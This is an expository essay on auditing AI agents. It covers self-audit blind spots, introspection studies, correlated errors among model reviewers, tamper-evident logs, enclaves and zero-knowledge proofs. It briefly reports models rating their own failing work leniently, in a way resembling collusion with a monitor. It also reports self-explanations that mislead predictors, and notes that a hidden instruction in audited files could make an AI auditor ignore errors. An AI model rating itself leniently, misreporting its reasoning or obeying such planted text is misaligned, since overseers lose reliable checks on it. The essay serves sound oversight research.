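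Models also miss some errors that they are able to correct. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a blind spot in which models leave an error in their own output but correct the identical error when it comes from a user or a tool. The blind-spot rate was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), the rate averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. The models evidently had the knowledge they needed. Changing the format can help a model catch errors like these, but not errors that look correct to it wherever they appear.

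The Unattested Agent's *The Entity That Acts Cannot Attest*, an opinion piece aimed at companies that hope to solve the problem with more logging, bluntly defends the premise about self-written records. Copying a log into secure storage protects its entries from later changes, whether they are true or false. The procurement agent could write "Account checked against the register" whether or not it had checked. If faulty agents write that line as often as sound ones, it doesn't change the customer's 10%.

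The piece supports its rule with comparisons, such as to flight recorders and the custody of police evidence, but no measurements. It also overstates the rule by claiming that every system of accountability follows it. Tax authorities accept self-reported returns because they can check them against records from employers and banks and penalise false returns. Similarly, the payment to 2086 left a record at the company's bank that the agent did not write. The premise applies most strongly to things that leave no trace elsewhere, including what the agent read and why it preferred one number to another.

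The fourth premise, that a self-audit has all three defects, is fully true only of an agent that reviews its own run in the same conversation, using its own log. Most objections to the argument concern a self-audit that avoids at least one of these defects.

### Interests, easy checks and fresh instances

The bias premise does not require an agent to have a motive for leniency. A language model arguably wants nothing, earns no fee and cannot lose a client, which removes some of the traditional threats to independence, such as an accountant's wish to protect a friend whose company is being audited. But the experiments found lenient ratings without showing that any model had a motive. Khullar and colleagues note that their models were very unlikely to be scheming, yet the result resembled collusion between an agent and its monitor. The company that runs the agent does have interests, and it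 decides when to request a self-audit, how to word the request and which reports to pass on.

Another objection is that checking can be easier than doing, so a model might recognise an error it could not avoid. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces this idea to psychology, where people recognise things they can't recall, and to computer science, where some solutions are hard to find but quick to verify. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) gives some support for it in language models, reporting that models trained only to judge their own solutions became about as good at solving the problems as models trained to solve them, and sometimes better.

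Models are not always better at checking answers than at producing them. *The Future of Facts* cites one study that found no gap between the two on a set of factual questions, though the paper disputes that finding. It also cites a study in which models were better at producing answers than at checking them.

If checking is easier, the shared-error premise is weaker for errors that a simple check would reveal. But comparing 2086 with 4471 is so simple that a rule-based check would be enough, so the customer doesn't need the agent to do it. The premise still holds where the reviewer has to judge which source to believe, because that requires the same judgement that failed the first time.

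The company could also have a new instance of the model, with no memory of the payment, review it. This is the most successful reply to the bias premise. Khullar and colleagues tested this kind of review in their experiment and recommend it as a fairly easy way to avoid the failure. The AUROC of 0.99 also counts against a strong version of the shared-error premise, because the model that wrote the failing patches could distinguish them from the working ones in a fresh context.

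It is unclear how far that extends beyond code. A model reading a patch can work through what the patch does, but a reviewer of the payment would have to decide again whether to trust an unverified note. Using a different model from the same developer may not solve the problem either. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies, one of which adjusted for quality, in which model judges favoured the output of models from their own family. The fresh instance also depends on whoever prepares its input. If it reads only the agent's log and the log omits the note, it cannot report the note.

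### Access to the agent's own states

You know whether you are hungry without watching yourself eat. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to illustrate privileged access, the philosophical term for a way of knowing one's own states that other people lack. The record premise would be weaker if agents had privileged access to the causes of their decisions, because a self-audit could then contain information that no outside auditor could obtain, and an agent's account of itself would tend to be true.

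Some experiments suggest that a model can predict and explain its own behaviour better than an outside model can. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so more accurately than a second model trained on the first model's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that a model's explanations help other models predict what it will do. These self-explanations were more useful than explanations by outside models that had given the same answer, even when the outside model was stronger.

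In the same experiments, between about 6% and 15% of self-explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a vehicle continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

Other results suggest that models often judge themselves from clues that an outside observer could also use. In a test described in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, models estimated their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is. A different model that read the same text estimated it equally well.

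*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined two kinds of experiment that had seemed to show introspection. In one, researchers sorted sentences according to a model's internal activations, and the model learned to predict the sorting from examples. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input text alone, and these matched or outperformed the models. When they sorted the sentences on an arbitrary basis unrelated to meaning, the models did little better than always guessing the most common group.

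In the other kind of experiment, researchers altered a model's activations and asked whether it detected the change. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they changed only the prompt, to push the model towards some concept. Four open models often reported that someone had altered their activations in these trials too, even after being instructed to distinguish the two kinds of change. The models seem to have detected something unusual without identifying what it was.

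*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests how to reconcile the findings. It accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned concepts, but it doesn't treat this as proof that models are aware of their own processing. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

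An outsider with the model's weights can also recreate most of the information in the agent's internal states. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, trained monitors to read a model's internal computations and predict whether a hint or an injected instruction had changed its answer. Some monitors used the original run, and others used a replay in which the researchers had paraphrased the text, reformatted it or added a new system prompt. Monitors with the original computations did best in every setting, but their AUROC was at most 0.014 higher than that of the best replay. The advantage was larger when paraphrasing the input changed the model's behaviour, so an outside auditor should replay the exact text where possible.

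To the extent that agents have privileged access, it is a good reason to ask them about their decisions, but it does not make their answers verifiable. A customer who reads "I relied on the register" can't tell whether the agent is reporting from real access or making a plausible guess, so the record premise stands until someone measures how often such reports are true.

### Proofs and the regress

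Some evidence can be checked without trusting whoever produced it. If an agent claims to have found the factors of a large number, anyone can multiply them to check. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention verifiable inference, a developing technique for proving mathematically how a model produced a given output. An agent could supply such a proof itself, and an auditor could verify it without relying on the agent's honesty.

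The record premise no longer applies to a statement that has a proof, but the proof establishes only that statement. It could show that a particular model produced the account number 2086 from a particular context, but not that the context was complete, that the register was up to date or that the payment complied with the company's rule. The agent's operator might also prove a statement that nobody needed and leave the one that mattered unproved. Someone else has to decide what needs proving and then check the proof, so outsiders are relying on that check rather than on the agent's opinion of itself.

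The regress objection is to the comparison with outside auditors, not to any of the four premises. If the agent needs an auditor because its word isn't enough, the auditor needs one too, and so does the auditor's auditor. No one can complete an endless series of audits, so every opinion ultimately rests on someone's unaudited word. An outside opinion therefore seems no better founded than a self-audit.

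Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that their scheme assumes that the protected hardware and the outside witness to the records are sound, that the parties do not collude through channels the grades do not cover, and that companies disclose their components truthfully. An audit with the highest grade could still fail if any of these assumptions were false.

Some audits give more assurance than others, even though the regress shows that none can give certainty. In the earlier example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the outside auditor is corrupt and will issue a clean report whatever it finds. A clean report then lowers the chance that the agent is faulty from 10% to 3.1%, compared with 2.2% if the auditor is certain to be honest. Even with a 50% chance of corruption, the figure is 6.3%, still lower than the 9.3% after a self-audit. The customer can therefore benefit from the report without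 auditing the auditor, and can stop adding audits when another would cost more than the remaining doubt justifies.

This reply depends on each layer failing for different reasons from the one below it. A second self-audit by the same agent adds another layer, but the fault that produced the first clean report may well produce a second one.

### Uses that remain

It is still useful for agents to check their own work. A self-audit can find errors with little effort, and an error that the company corrects before paying is worth finding even if an outsider would not have believed the report. Asking for the review in the same conversation saves computation, because the model has already processed the text, but Khullar and colleagues warn that it is likely to make the review less accurate.

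A self-audit can also produce evidence for others to check, such as the agent's claim that it took 2086 from its memory, but wrong leads can waste their time. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested methods for getting models to report hidden behaviours and found that, with an earlier method, 59% of responses named a distinctive behaviour other than the one in question. The paper's own method reduced this to 29%, which would still give an auditor many false leads.

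The person or system that checks an agent's self-audit should not simply repeat it. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that language models' ratings of another model's behaviour tended to agree with that model's description of itself, whereas human ratings of the same behaviour did not. A second model's agreement with a self-audit may therefore look like corroboration when it isn't.

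A self-audit is most persuasive when it reports a fault. In the earlier example, such a report raised the customer's estimate of the chance of a fault from 10% to 36%, while a clean report moved it by less than one percentage point. Courts and auditors give weight to a person's damaging admission because people usually have reasons to hide one. That reasoning applies poorly to a model that may have no interests, so the weight its admission deserves depends on how often agents without faults report one by mistake.

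The rate of false confessions varies widely between models. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about undesirable or unusual traits that nobody had trained into them. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to four of the traits, including inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of being faulty, and faulty agents admit their fault 30% of the time. An admission then raises the chance of a fault to 63% if sound agents confess 2% of the time, but only to 14% if they confess 20% of the time.

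An agent's general admission about its reliability can be useless as evidence. The Accounting Today article reports that chatbots, when asked, agreed that a user could not fully verify their reliability, but reliable and unreliable chatbots would both say this. An agent's statement that it paid account 2086 without consulting the register is far more useful, because a reliable agent would seldom make it and an auditor can check it against the register's log of lookups.

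## Errors shared by auditor and audited agent

A company could ask a second model to check the agent's admission against the register's log, or to review the payment to 2086 from the beginning. The review adds little if the second model misses whatever the agent missed. Suppose each of them misses 10% of wrong account numbers. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of the errors will get past both. Forty years ago, two software engineers tested this assumption of unrelated mistakes on human programmers and found that it did not hold.

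### Separate programmers, common mistakes

One way to make critical software more reliable is to have several people write the same program separately, run all the versions and accept the majority answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether versions written separately also fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 test cases, and then all 27 ran on a million more.

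The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests, when their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such tests if failures were independent. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the programmers had made the same mistake. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true once a computer has rounded the numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They caution that they tested a single application, and that separate versions may still be useful even if they are less reliable than the theory predicts.

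Eckhardt and Lee had modeled hard inputs mathematically a year earlier. Applied to an audit, their model assigns each fault a probability h of escaping a reviewer. Two reviewers who work separately both miss that fault with probability h², and the average of h² over all faults equals the square of the average h plus the variance of h. Suppose reviewers miss 5% of easy faults and 55% of hard ones, and one fault in ten is hard. Each reviewer misses 10% of faults overall, but both miss 3.25%, rather than the 1% they would both miss if all faults were equally hard to find.

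In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. In the million-test run, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against an expected 115. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

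A majority vote of three programs still reduced the average number of failed tests, from 387 for a single program to 131. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed fewer than one test on average.

### The chance that both miss

Let p be the probability that the agent misses a fault, and suppose the auditor misses faults at the same rate. The correlation ρ between their misses is the covariance, P(both miss) − p², divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which here is p(1 − p). Rearranging gives:

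P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose the agent and the auditor each miss 10% of faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With ρ = 0, the share of faults that both miss is 10% × 10% = 1%. With ρ = 1, it is 10%, so the auditor catches none of the faults that the agent missed. With ρ = 0.4375, it is 4.9%, so the auditor misses about half of the faults that the agent missed, although it misses only 10% of faults overall.

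If the miss rates differ, the formula becomes p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

A similar calculation shows how much a larger panel adds. Suppose n reviewers have the same miss rate and every pair has correlation ρ. The share of reviewers who miss a fault then has variance p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n. For independent reviewers it would be p(1 − p) / n. The effective number of reviewers is the number of independent ones that would give the same variance:

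effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine reviewers with ρ = 0.4375 count as 9 / 4.5 = 2 independent reviewers. The effective number stays below 1/ρ, or about 2.3, no matter how many reviewers are added.

### How often language models share errors

The figure of two effective reviewers comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items from each of four test sets. In the main set, MNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

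| Test set | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single model | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (how two sentences relate) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (same task, other sentences) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (the more plausible of two hypotheses) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (the better of two responses) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

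On MNLI, all nine models were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, the expected number of items that all nine got wrong would be less than one. When all nine chose the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. If audits behave like this task, an auditor would be seriously mistaken to treat nine approvals of a payment as near-certainty.

Rewording the prompt barely changed the effective number, and asking the models to reason first lowered it to 1.94. Choosing models from different vendors helped surprisingly little. The average correlation was 0.39 between models from different families and about 0.44 between models from the same family, and each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of models from different families.

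Shared errors may depend more on the models' accuracy than on whether they have the same developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. The 33% baseline is a little low, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Having the same developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5.

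*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern on RewardBench. The errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a higher average correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of three vendors' models on 568 questions. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

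The best evidence that models do not share most of their errors comes from agent tasks. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), models checked agents' work against written criteria. The errors of three leading models overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. For instance, GPT-5.4 was too strict on the coding tasks, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

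An overlap like this is hard to compare with a correlation because it depends on how often the models err. If it means the errors both models made as a fraction of all errors either made, two models that err independently would overlap by about 5% when each errs 10% of the time, and by 18% when each errs 30% of the time. The result is compatible with anything from a modest correlation to none. The task is also closer to auditing than sentence classification is, so a correlation of 0.4 may be too pessimistic for audits.

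### A common cause and a possible floor

Reliability engineers have a simple model of shared failure, and Ghanem and Al-Bander apply it to auditors. With probability γ, a common cause makes every reviewer miss the fault. Otherwise, each reviewer misses it independently with probability q. For k reviewers:

P(all miss) = γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

The value of γ is based on the result for Kohli's panel, rounded to two effective votes, and on the assumption that each reviewer misses 10% of faults. This gives ρ = 0.4375, γ = 0.046 and q = 0.056. Two reviewers both miss 4.9% of faults. Adding similar reviewers reduces only the part of this rate that comes from independent misses, so the rate cannot fall below γ, or 4.6%.

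In this model, a common cause accounts for 46% of each reviewer's misses. The corresponding share expected under IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic systems, is roughly 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics of diverse design. The 46% comes from models that classified sentences and were wrong about a third of the time, and nobody has shown that this figure applies to auditors who miss 10% of faults.

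Toeda, who replicated the study, objected that correlations between pairs of reviewers don't imply the floor. He matched the miss rate and correlation with a model in which faults vary continuously in difficulty, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, and no fault is certain to escape every reviewer.

| Reviewers | All miss: common cause | All miss: varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
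| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |
| No limit | 4.6% | 0% |

Data on pairs cannot distinguish the two columns. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this and now describe 4.6% as the highest floor consistent with the data, not an estimate of the floor. The effective number of reviewers doesn't reflect the difference between the columns either. It is two for the nine reviewers in both, but faults are five times as likely to escape all nine in the first column.

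Kohli reports how often all nine models were right or wrong on the same item, which allows a rough test. On MNLI, the average error rate was 32.5% and the average correlation was 0.391. From these values, the common-cause model predicts that all nine will be wrong on about 16% of items and all nine right on 12%. The varying-difficulty model predicts about 5% and 29%, close to the observed 5.1% and 29%. At least on that task, the evidence strongly favours Toeda's alternative, although it can't rule out a small floor. A floor also remains plausible for certain faults, such as an injected instruction that deceives every model in a family.

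Without a floor, adding reviewers helps, but slowly. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) shows that in this kind of model, the chance that every reviewer misses a fault falls as a power of the number of reviewers, rather than exponentially as it does when reviewers are independent. Three independent reviewers who each miss 10% of faults would let 0.1% through. With the correlation in the table, reaching 0.1% would take more than 60 reviewers.

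### A comparison built on declared numbers

Ghanem and Al-Bander's numerical study uses the common-cause model to compare whole audits, with inputs they assumed rather than measured. An audit succeeds if a second reviewer catches a fault that the agent missed, the auditor reports it, and the fault has left evidence the auditor can trust. They assumed that 90% of misses have a common cause when the auditor uses the agent's own model family, and 5% when the auditor has entirely different components, including a rule-based check. They also assumed that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds and an outside firm 90%.

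| Audit (all inputs declared, not measured) | Agent's misses caught | Catches reported | Caught and reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 9.9% | 60% | 5.9% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident records | 9.9% | 90% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different components, attested records | 85.9% | 60% | 51.6% |

The 5.9% covers only the two types of fault that would show up in the provider's logs. The first audit finds none of the other two types, so its worst case across all four is zero. The 8.9% and 51.6% are the equivalent worst cases for the other audits. With these declared inputs, an internal team gains far more by using different technology than a company gains by hiring an outside firm that uses the same model family as the agent.

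The size of that advantage is uncertain. When Ghanem and Al-Bander varied the common-cause share from 80% to 95% and the internal team's reporting rate from 40% to 80%, the 5.9% figure became anything from 2.0% to 15.7%. If the third audit's different components were no better than an ordinary change of vendor at catching the faults that no rule settles, its figure would fall from 51.6% to 30.6%. These alternative inputs are also assumptions, so the ranges show how sensitive the model is to them, not how likely each value is.

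More seriously, Kohli found only a small difference between same-family and different-family pairs. In the common-cause model, an auditor catches a share (1 − p)(1 − ρ) of the agent's misses. With p still at a declared 10%, Kohli's correlations imply a share of 51% for another model from the same family and 55% for one from a different family. At the declared reporting rates, the ranking then reverses, because the outside firm would catch and report about 46% of the agent's misses and an internal team that had only changed vendor would catch and report about 33%.

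Kohli's same-family pairs were different models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. An auditor with exactly the same model, tools and safeguards as the agent could be much closer to the declared 90%. The study therefore supports a warning about identical systems more strongly than it supports choosing a different vendor over an outside auditor.

### Changing the reviewing model

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether using a second model helps reviewers find errors, in a task that resembles an audit. The reviewers checked 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by another developer's model raised this to 56.7%.

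The improvement may not come from the difference between models. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been a better reviewer. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than same-model review. The records of the same-model reviews are also weak. They contain no raw output, and Song excluded one run that might not have been genuine.

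A less accurate auditor can, in principle, be the better choice if its mistakes differ from the agent's. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of a group of open-weight models. Suppose the agent misses 10% of faults. An auditor that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.42 between its misses and the agent's, would leave 4.8% of all faults missed by both. One that misses 25%, with a correlation of 0.07, would leave 3.4%. These miss rates are invented, and the weaker model might raise many more false alarms. Whoever chooses the auditor should first compare candidates on known faults.

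If the errors come from difficult inputs, changing the model may not help much. The company could instead make the inputs easier, for example by refusing bank account changes sent in an attached note and requiring suppliers to use a standard form.

### Rules and people

A rule that compares the account paid with the register would have caught the payment to 2086, whatever the note said. But the program running the check can share a fault with the agent if both read the register through the same faulty connection. The people who wrote the rule may also have misunderstood the company's policy in the same way as those who set up the agent. And a rule covers only what its writers thought of, so this one would approve a duplicate invoice as long as the account number was right.

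A model can check things that no rule covers, but it may catch more errors only because it flags more work as wrong. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) compared model reviewers with exact checks on mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 missed relatively few wrong answers, but it flagged 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong.

False alarms can make the payments that go through less reliable. Suppose 100 payments pass a first check and 10 of them are wrong. A second check with the same blind spots stops none of the 10 but blocks 5 correct payments. The share of wrong payments among those that go through rises from 10% to 10.5%. Ghanem and Al-Bander credit Toeda with the general result and acknowledge that their study leaves out the cost of false alarms.

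People who repeat a check themselves share none of the agent's software, though they may struggle with the same hard cases. The numerical study gives no figure for this remedy, because its human team only decides whether to report what the second agent finds. Kohli's results give it some support. On 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models had only 2.67 effective votes, so they shared some errors that most people would have avoided. Kohli also estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for panels of ten people, but that comparison favours people because the most common human answer was counted as correct.

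For the payment, repeating the check means looking up the supplier's account in the register, not reading the agent's summary.

Human checks can also replace the declared correlation with a measured one. Suppose people establish that 200 payments in a test set are wrong, and the agent and its auditor each miss 20 of them. If they miss 10 of the same ones, the joint miss rate is 5%, and the formula gives ρ = (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.44. If they miss only 2 of the same ones, the correlation is zero. To find out whether adding reviewers would eventually stop helping, the company would need to test at least three on the same faults. It would probably need more, because Toeda's calculations give similar joint miss rates for three reviewers with a 1% floor (3.33%) and with no floor (3.20%).

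## Records the audited party cannot alter

A record's value as evidence depends on who could have falsified it. Even independent reviewers will reach the same wrong conclusion if they work from the same false record. Suppose that, after the supplier complains, someone at the agent's vendor changes the logged payment from 2086 to 4471. Anyone who compared the log with the supplier register would then wrongly conclude that the agent had followed the company's rule.

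### From the agent's account to signed logs

The agent's own account is the easiest to falsify, because the agent can describe a register lookup that never took place. If the surrounding software writes the log and the agent has no access to the file, the agent can't alter the record. But the company that operates the agent still can, and so can the provider that stores the log or anyone who controls the server.

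Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a log on four levels:

- None: anyone with access can edit an entry unnoticed.
- Append-only: nobody can delete or reorder entries.
- Hash-chained: each entry contains a hash of the one before it. A hash is a short value calculated from a record, and changing the record changes the hash, so an edited entry no longer matches the next one.
- Signed: a secret key produces a signature for each entry or batch, which outsiders can check without having the key.

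Even the top level doesn't protect against tampering by whoever holds the signing key. If the vendor holds it, the vendor can change the payment to 4471, recalculate every later hash and sign the new version. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore also require outside witnesses to the log before they give its records their second-highest evidence grade.

### A hash tree with four payments

Witnesses need to keep only a single value, not a copy of the log. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, reduces all the entries to that value, called the root. The following example uses a toy hash, the remainder after dividing the account number by 97.

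| Record | Account paid | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1350 | 89 |
| 2 | 7702 | 39 |
| 3 | 2086 | 49 |
| 4 | 5518 | 86 |

To combine two hashes, multiply the first by 10, add the second and again take the remainder after dividing by 97:

- Records 1 and 2: 10 × 89 + 39 = 929, which leaves 56.
- Records 3 and 4: 10 × 49 + 86 = 576, which leaves 91.
- Root: 10 × 56 + 91 = 651, which leaves 69.

The vendor sends the root, 69, to the witnesses on the day of the payments. Months later, an auditor asks for record 3 and receives it with an inclusion proof, the two hashes needed to recalculate the root. These are 86 for record 4 and 56 for records 1 and 2 together. If the record still shows 2086, the auditor gets 49, then 91, then 69, which matches the witnesses' value. If someone has changed it to 4471, the auditor gets 9, then 79, then 57, and the check fails.

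The vendor could rebuild the tree around the false record, but the new root would be 57, and the witnesses would still have the original root, 69. The toy hash is easy to cheat, since account 2183 has the same hash as 2086. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash. Inclusion proofs also stay short as the log grows, and a log of a million records needs only 20 hashes for each proof.

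The root changes as the vendor adds payments, so the auditor also needs a consistency proof that the new tree contains the old one unaltered. This proof and the witnesses prevent the vendor from showing one history to the auditor and another to the supplier. Ghanem and Al-Bander take the design from certificate transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites.

The vendor can still falsify a record before its hash enters the tree. If the software had logged 4471 from the start, the tree would have preserved that false entry. The auditor therefore also needs evidence of which program wrote the record.

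### Remote attestation

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected area whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the owner of the machine can't read or change it. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which program is running there:

1. As the enclave starts, the hardware calculates a hash of the software loaded into it.
2. The software creates a pair of keys. The private key stays inside the enclave.
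3. The hardware signs a statement containing the software's hash and the public key. It uses a secret key of its own that nobody can extract.
4. The auditor checks this signature with the manufacturer and compares the hash with that of the published program.
5. If both checks succeed, anything signed with the enclave's private key must have come from that program.

If the procurement agent and its logging software run this way, the vendor can no longer pass off a false payment record as the agent's. The auditor would check the attestation, then the signature on each record, then whether the witnessed log includes that record.

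The operator could still falsify what reaches the enclave. If the operator controls the connection to the supplier register, it could send back a false account number, and the software would record it. The register would have to sign its replies to prevent this. The auditor also has to trust the hardware manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the enclave. Researchers have broken enclaves several times, for example by manipulating memory or interrupts.

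### Audits inside an enclave

Enclaves can also protect the audit itself. A developer may not want to hand over its model, and an auditor may not want the developer to see the test questions in advance. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) has each side encrypt its part and send it to an enclave. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the data. A customer can later ask for an attestation that a reply came from the model that was tested.

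The test used Llama-3.1-8B on three benchmarks, with 500 prompts each. The enclave ran on an ordinary processor and produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor (GPU). The paper's headline figure is a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but its table shows that this is the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave. With the enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the GPU cost of $0.12.

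The enclave also had too little memory for the full model, so the experiment used a compressed version. It answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full model on the GPU. The attestation can prove that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but not that the two behave alike.

Newer GPUs with enclave support should remove much of this overhead. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured a throughput overhead of 35% to 63% for a language model on an NVIDIA H200, with less overhead for larger batches and longer inputs. That is still substantial for a company that runs agents all day, but far less than a factor of 48.

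*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) puts an AI auditor, rather than a fixed test, in the enclave. The auditor reads the audited party's private files and answers an outsider's questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer reveals at most two bits of information, so 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits, too few to reconstruct the files. Both sides sign a hash chain that records every file the auditor reads. Rowstron tried the method on the code of 21 computer-science papers, with questions such as whether the code implemented the system its paper described.

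The hash chain can't stop the audited party from using a file to deceive the auditor. If the party's code contains a hidden instruction to ignore errors, the auditor may obey it, and the chain only preserves proof that the auditor read the file. In the prototype, the auditor also sends material to an outside model. The audited party chooses this model and provides the access key. The attestation covers the program in the enclave but not the outside model, which does most of the reasoning.

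### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof offers similar assurance but relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. It shows that a hidden value satisfies a stated condition without revealing anything else about the value. A developer first publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. The developer can then prove that those weights produced a particular output from a particular input, which is one form of verifiable inference.

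Such proofs require far more computation than the original calculation. Ghanem and Al-Bander don't consider verifiable inference ready for use with the largest models. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) tests methods of verifying inference, including zero-knowledge proofs, on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

The same technique can show that a developer calculated an attribution correctly. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LIME, which varies the input at random and fits a linear model to the results, much as ContextCite does. Without a proof, a bank that refuses a loan could calculate the explanation with a fairer model, or keep drawing random samples until the explanation looked harmless. In ExpProof, the bank commits to its model and to a random number before the customer supplies a second random number. The two numbers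 together determine the samples, so neither side can choose them.

A proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check. But the neural networks had only two layers of 16 units each, so we can infer little about language models from these times. A valid proof also doesn't make the attribution method a good one. In the case where either the note or the memory was enough to produce 2086, a developer could honestly prove that both had a leave-one-out score of zero.

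ExpProof also does not detect a model trained to give innocuous explanations for biased decisions. Yadav and colleagues suggest adding a proof of how the developer trained the model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long such proofs would take for models with up to 13 billion parameters, but it adds up the times of separate operations rather than timing a proof of a complete training run.

In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) show how to prove that a committed model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence is close enough to its accuracy in every confidence bin. They wanted to catch institutions that make a model appear uncertain about people they would rather not serve. In one test, they lowered a credit model's confidence for applicants under 35 with low credit scores who wanted home-improvement loans. Accuracy stayed at about 92% and the expected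 calibration error rose from 0.009 to 0.029, but the error in the affected confidence bin was 0.11.

The cost of a proof rises steeply with the size of the model.

| Model | Time per test case | Data exchanged per test case |
|---|---|---|
| Toy classifier | 0.033 seconds | 0.44 MB |
| Credit risk | 0.42 seconds | 2.79 MB |
| Income | 0.73 seconds | 4.84 MB |
| Age from a photograph (estimated) | 333 seconds | 1.27 GB |

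At the last rate, 1,000 test cases would take almost four days and more than a terabyte of data.

The choice of test cases matters as much as the proof. Rabanser and colleagues found that detection became less reliable as they removed cases from the affected group. For the 1,000 payments discussed earlier, a developer could prove that the calibration error was exactly zero, even though the agent performed poorly on changed accounts. The auditor should therefore choose the cases and require a separate proof for each group that matters.

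### Intact but incomplete records

Attestation shows which code ran but not whether it behaved well. An attested agent can still pay the wrong account, though the auditor will have strong evidence of the payment. A genuine record can also mislead if part of it is missing.

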